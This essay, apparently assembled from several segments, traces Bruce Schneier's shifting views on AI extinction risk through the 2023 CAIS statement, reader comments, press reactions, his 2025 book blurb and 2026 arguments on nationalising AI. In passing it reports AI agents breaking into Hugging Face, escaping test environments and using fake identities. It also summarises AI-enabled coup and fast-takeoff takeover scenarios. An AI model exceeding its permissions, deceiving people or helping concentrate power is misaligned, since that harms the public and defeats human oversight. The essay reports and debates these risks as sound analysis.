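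Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that the plan can fully succeed. A ruler who automates his state comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain the machines, and those engineers could delay a warning of a coup unnoticed. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians," after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. This is the only one of Schneier's 2026 arguments discussed here that puts a limit on how far AI can concentrate power. The limit holds only while AI needs engineers, though, and Gunitsky mentions a prominent researcher who was convinced that AI soon won't need them.

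In November, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* that AI's effect on democracy depends mostly on the economic system around it. He repeated his familiar remedies: liability for AI companies, breaking up monopolies, taxes, regulation and public AI. But he now doubted that markets could accommodate all of them, and he warned that "as long as money controls politics, very little will get done." Two days after that piece first appeared, he and Sanders took their case to the Democrats, who might act on it. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) wrote that the midterm elections had shown the party had no compelling plan for AI.

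### Would public ownership make AI safer?

A publicly owned AI could still show genie behavior, because the gaps in people's instructions don't depend on who owns the model. If OpenAI had been a national laboratory in July and had run the same test with the same precautions, its models could still have broken into Hugging Face. Spreading AI more widely doesn't solve this either, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

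*The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, makes a similar objection. It describes AI as a weapon for cheapening labor and concentrating power, and argues that nationalizing it "does nothing to change that." The article is concerned with work rather than catastrophe, but it uses the same reasoning, that a new owner doesn't change what the technology does.

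Ownership could still affect safety by changing how fast people build. Schneier and Sanders expect public laboratories to cooperate instead of competing on ever larger training runs. That should reduce accidents if haste causes them. But they present cooperation as a way to save energy and money, and a nationalized American laboratory would still have Chinese rivals. On 11 August they had argued that China's success with open models made any pledge to scale back deployment futile. Schneier does not appear to have replied directly to the objection that a dangerous system stays dangerous under public ownership.

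The converse worry is that central control, even in the name of safety, would itself concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize a country, perhaps with an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders. A government that took over the leading laboratories would have much of what such a coup requires. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar," raised a related fear about Senator Sanders's plan, warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress and that conservatives should fear a central government AI.

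Schneier has replied to this worry, at least in part. In their June 2023 *Foreign Policy* essay, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), he and Sanders conceded that the US government was "by no means a perfect beacon of transparency" but considered it too risky to leave AI entirely to Silicon Valley. The 2026 plan also divides some of the power by having local or regional bodies own the data centers. But national laboratories would get the models, which are what someone planning a coup would want.

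Schneier doesn't trust the present government much either. In March 2026, when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier in a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, he and Sanders warned readers not to bet that either side was acting in the public interest. They concluded that Americans must "renovate" their democratic structures. Nationalization would be much safer after that renovation, but the plan they published in August would start whenever the companies failed.

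## How did security specialists and readers concerned with AI risk respond?

Most replies to Schneier's June 2023 post came in the comments beneath it. No published response by a named security specialist has been found. The specialists who spoke up that week were responding to the CAIS statement, and the trade coverage found for this period doesn't mention Schneier.

### The comment thread

About twenty people, mostly under pseudonyms, wrote the 51 comments under Schneier's post, and three of them (Winter, Clive Robinson and modem phonemes) wrote about half. They are not a representative sample of the security profession, and one long exchange is about whether an embryo is a person. Still, nobody argued that runaway AI would kill everyone, and several readers thought Schneier was already giving AI too much credit.

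The most common view was that people are the danger. A commenter called LeeC described AI as "inert Zeroes & Ones," unlike viruses or nuclear weapons, and told people worried about AI to "focus solely on the HUMAN risks." Robinson agreed that technology does harm only when a "Directing Mind" is behind it, but was gloomier about the outcome. He expected that if technology does end humanity, it will happen over several generations, through greed and lack of foresight.

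An anonymous reader replied to LeeC that this sounded a lot like "Guns don't kill people; people do." That reply seems stronger now than it did in 2023, because nobody told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. The incident is less of a problem for Robinson's version of the argument. He pointed out the next day that the law traces harm back to a directing *or negligent* mind. Schneier argued something close to this in 2026, when he objected that the phrase "going rogue" excuses the people who prompted the models.

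Other readers thought language models were overrated. One of them, markm, called ChatGPT "just ELIZA with a bigger database," referring to a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by turning people's own words into questions. Winter answered a similar dismissal by asking what had happened to get from "just some artificial neurons" to essays that students could hand in to pass exams. Winter's argument was stronger even then, and agents that can find their way out of a test environment have more or less settled the dispute.

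One of the sceptical comments is signed "Vesselin Bontchev," the name of a well-known Bulgarian antivirus researcher, but it is unconfirmed whether he wrote it. The commenter was afraid "that humans will become as stupid as AI," not that AI would become as smart as humans. No other commenter is identifiable as a prominent security professional.

Two readers objected to Schneier's comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, for different reasons. A reader called Impossibly Stupid said that it mixed up categories, since machine learning is a tool, while pandemics and nuclear war are threats that come from tools. A reader called N thought the comparison too mild. N wrote that pandemics and nuclear weapons are limited in scope, whereas software that replaces workers can spread around the world quickly, and that people who can't earn money for food eventually revolt.

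Louis Conover's comment is probably the best in the thread because its argument doesn't depend on AI being clever or malicious. Conover wrote that a neural network's behavior comes from a huge number of connection weights that mean nothing individually, so nobody can ask the system to explain a decision in detail. Conover added that organizations that buy AI to avoid paying people won't pay for a second decision process that someone could question or challenge. Winter objected that researchers were working on explainable AI and that most medical specialists refuse to hand treatment decisions to opaque systems. But the anonymous reader checked Winter's reference and found no example of an explainable language model in it. Robinson expected officials to exploit the opacity by blaming the computer, and cited Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money back from welfare recipients.

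Hardly anyone discussed why Schneier had signed. Erdem Memisyazici told him, "Sounds like you got caught in a soundbite," which is a little too kind, since the word "extinction" was in the sentence he signed and not only in the headlines. Robinson reported that the print edition of Metro, a free British newspaper, said the experts were worried about jobs and political upheaval, not about machines deciding to kill us. He said the online version left that paragraph out. If he copied it correctly, at least one newspaper softened the statement even more than Schneier did.

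The last theme was climate change. pattiM called AI a "great, abstract, and, mostly, apolitical distraction" from a danger that was already killing people. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle this, because they compared extinction with AI's other harms, not with climate change. But the Center for AI Safety lists the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock among the signatories, and they at least didn't think worrying about one problem meant neglecting the other.

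### Officials, trade press and other signatories

The most senior security official to speak that week was Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and infrastructure. The day after CAIS published its statement, she urged AI companies to "think about what you can do to slow this down," according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. At the same event, she called AI and China "the two epoch defining challenges of our time," according to Nextgov's *AI and China are ‘defining challenges of our time,’ CISA director says* (2023), and asked companies to consider regulating themselves.

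Easterly had compared AI with nuclear weapons before CAIS did. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted her as saying the previous month that nuclear weapons "were controlled by governments and there was no incentive to use them." Neither is true of AI, so she seems to have seen the comparison as a reason for more alarm, while Schneier used it to argue against panic. She was not criticizing his post, which he published the day after she spoke.

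The trade press focused more on who had signed than on how AI might cause deaths. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’*, filed under cybersecurity, quoted Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner. She found it "without precedent" for entrepreneurs to say that their own technology could wipe out humanity, and noted that competition kept them working on it anyway. The article also cited an analysis that found the media paid too much attention to existential risks and too little to inequality and other present harms.

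*AI extinction risk*, a post on the blog of the software security company ReversingLabs, mostly collected other people's reactions. One reader compared the executives to the head of Exxon warning about climate change from the deck of a new oil platform. Another, chefandy, knew several of the signatories personally and defended them as principled sceptics of the tech business who "don't sign their name to any ol' open letter." That may be true of those signatories, but Schneier, also a principled sceptic of the tech business, had signed the statement without paying attention to its most important word.

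Some of Schneier's peers signed the statement, including Dawn Song; Martin Hellman, one of three Turing Award winners the Center for AI Safety counted among the signatories; and Audrey Tang, who chaired Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security. Their signatures are evidence that concern about AI was respectable in the field, but weaker evidence that the field feared extinction, because a signature doesn't record how the signer interpreted the statement. Schneier would have looked as convinced as Hellman if he hadn't written his post.

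The closest thing to a detailed attack on the extinction argument from someone in security is *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024), a blog post apparently by the security researcher Thomas Dullien. It doesn't mention Schneier, and argues against the "fast takeoff" scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction. In that scenario, an AI improves itself, gains an immense technological lead and kills everyone before anyone can respond.

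Dullien's main objection is that nobody, however intelligent, can invent much without experiments. Textbooks often use biased coins as examples, but when he and another mathematician tried to make one with pliers and tape, they found it very hard to get even a reliable 52:48 bias. An AI that had only read about coins wouldn't know this. He also assumes that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document the big chipmakers ever put on a computer, yet China still couldn't make the most advanced chips, because much of the necessary knowledge was never written down. He adds that every move in a conflict carries risk, so an AI at war with humanity would make mistakes and people would notice. This is a version of the early-warning argument that Schneier took from Brooks.

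These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could go from invention to extinction in a few days, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could happen at all, because an AI could run experiments slowly, with human help, while it still seemed useful. Dullien also asks how quickly a sperm whale with all of humanity's written knowledge and an email account could kill everyone. That scenario has seemed less absurd since 2026, when an agent in the British tests started using fake identities.

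### "Something like a retraction"

Readers who feared extinction had treated the statement as a turning point. On LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed the danger for years, one commenter was pleased that none of the signatories could now deny having said that AI could cause extinction. The commenter later added that this might not hold and that signatories could still find ways to back out. Schneier backed away from the extinction claim two days after the statement was released.

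Another commenter reported that Schneier had posted "something like a retraction" and summarized his explanation accurately. That wording is about right, since Schneier took back only the word "extinction." The news drew little reaction, though one reader took it as support for replacing petitions with a survey asking prominent people how likely they thought each risk was. Such a survey would have revealed Schneier's disagreement before his name went on the list. It would also have produced a less impressive list because, as another commenter had already explained, adding claims to a statement makes it more likely that someone whose signature you want will refuse.

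The comparison that had misled Schneier also bothered at least one commenter on the other side, who argued that nuclear war can't cause extinction and so doesn't belong in the same sentence as AI. Someone replied that this was splitting hairs. But Schneier and the commenter had both noticed that the examples in the statement's second half are milder than the danger in its first, and they drew opposite conclusions about which half to believe.

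### The 2025 endorsement

In 2025 Schneier endorsed a book that sounds much more extreme than the 2023 statement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they want governments to halt its development immediately. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about this for decades. They give humanity only about a 0.5 to 2 percent chance of survival, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*.

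In his two-sentence endorsement, Schneier calls the book a "sober but highly readable" one "on the very real risks of AI." He writes that "both skeptics and believers need to understand the authors' arguments" and that they should "work to ensure that our AI future is more beneficial than harmful."

This commits him to the view that AI's risks are real and that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments deserve attention from people who reject them. "Sober" also implies that he didn't find the book hysterical. But he doesn't call the arguments correct or say which risks he means. In a blurb for a book about extinction, "the very real risks" most naturally includes extinction, and if Schneier meant that, he had changed his mind since 2023. He could also have meant only the catastrophic risks he had accepted all along.

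His last phrase is much milder than the book. The writer Tim Urban, who also praised the book, says Yudkowsky and Soares want the development of superhuman AI halted because they believe humanity is "nowhere near ready" to make the transition to it safely. Schneier weighs benefits against harms when he talks about AI and democracy. He doesn't endorse a halt, and by July 2026 he was calling a pause in AI research futile.

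In his praise for the book, Schneier mentions skeptics and believers without saying which he is. Others who praised it made their positions clearer. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear security adviser in the Obama White House, thought it made a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was "skeptical" that AI was on course to cause extinction, though he conceded that his doubt might be a failure of imagination. Suzanne Spaulding, who once led the agency that became CISA, told readers they didn't have to agree with the book's predictions.

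A shorter version of the praise on Yudkowsky and Soares's website keeps only Schneier's first sentence, which removes his mention of skeptics and makes him sound more like a convert. It also omits Spaulding's remark about not having to agree. These cuts were probably ordinary trimming and not an attempt to hide dissent, because the shorter version keeps Shanahan's doubts about extinction.

A long-time reader of Schneier's blog was "quite surprised" when MIRI announced the endorsements on LessWrong in *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reader knew him for writing about deliberate misuse of AI, such as propaganda or flooding the government with fake public comments, and would have called him "scornful of concerns about x-risk or alignment." (X-risk is existential risk, and alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend.) The reader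 cited two essays as evidence, probably the June 2023 post and the one about three factions, which Schneier reposted that October as *AI Risks* (2023).

The post calls the danger worth taking seriously, so "scornful" is too strong for it, but the word fairly describes how the factions essay treats the doomsayers' associates. The surprise also makes sense, because Schneier's long run of essays about AIs that do harm by accident, which is much closer to what alignment researchers worry about, came a year later.

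MIRI hadn't expected his support either. A commenter who helped send out the book said that, apart from the usual allies, they had mostly picked people whose endorsement would be helpful, whether or not they were likely to agree. The commenter would have bet beforehand on Schneier "strongly disagreeing and not wanting to endorse," but Schneier liked the book "at least enough to blurb it."

Another reader objected that blurbs are very weak evidence, because a publisher can approach any number of famous people and print only the kind replies. A job applicant's references are also hand-picked, but from a short list of people who know the applicant's work. Others answered that such endorsements are hard to get, and that their value lay more in making the subject respectable than in proving the book right. That seems correct, especially for Schneier. His blurb is decent evidence that a well-known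 security expert thought the book worth arguing with, but it is very weak evidence about the odds of extinction, and he didn't offer it as such.

The endorsement doesn't seem to have changed his priorities. In *Bruce Schneier*, a late 2025 Plutopia News Network interview about his own book on democracy, he said that people often confuse the evils of AI with the evils of the corporations that control it: "It's not the technology's fault. It's the fault of the monopolists." He was answering people who see nothing good in AI, not people who fear extinction, but the remark would be strange coming from someone who accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis that a superhuman AI would kill everyone no matter who owned it.
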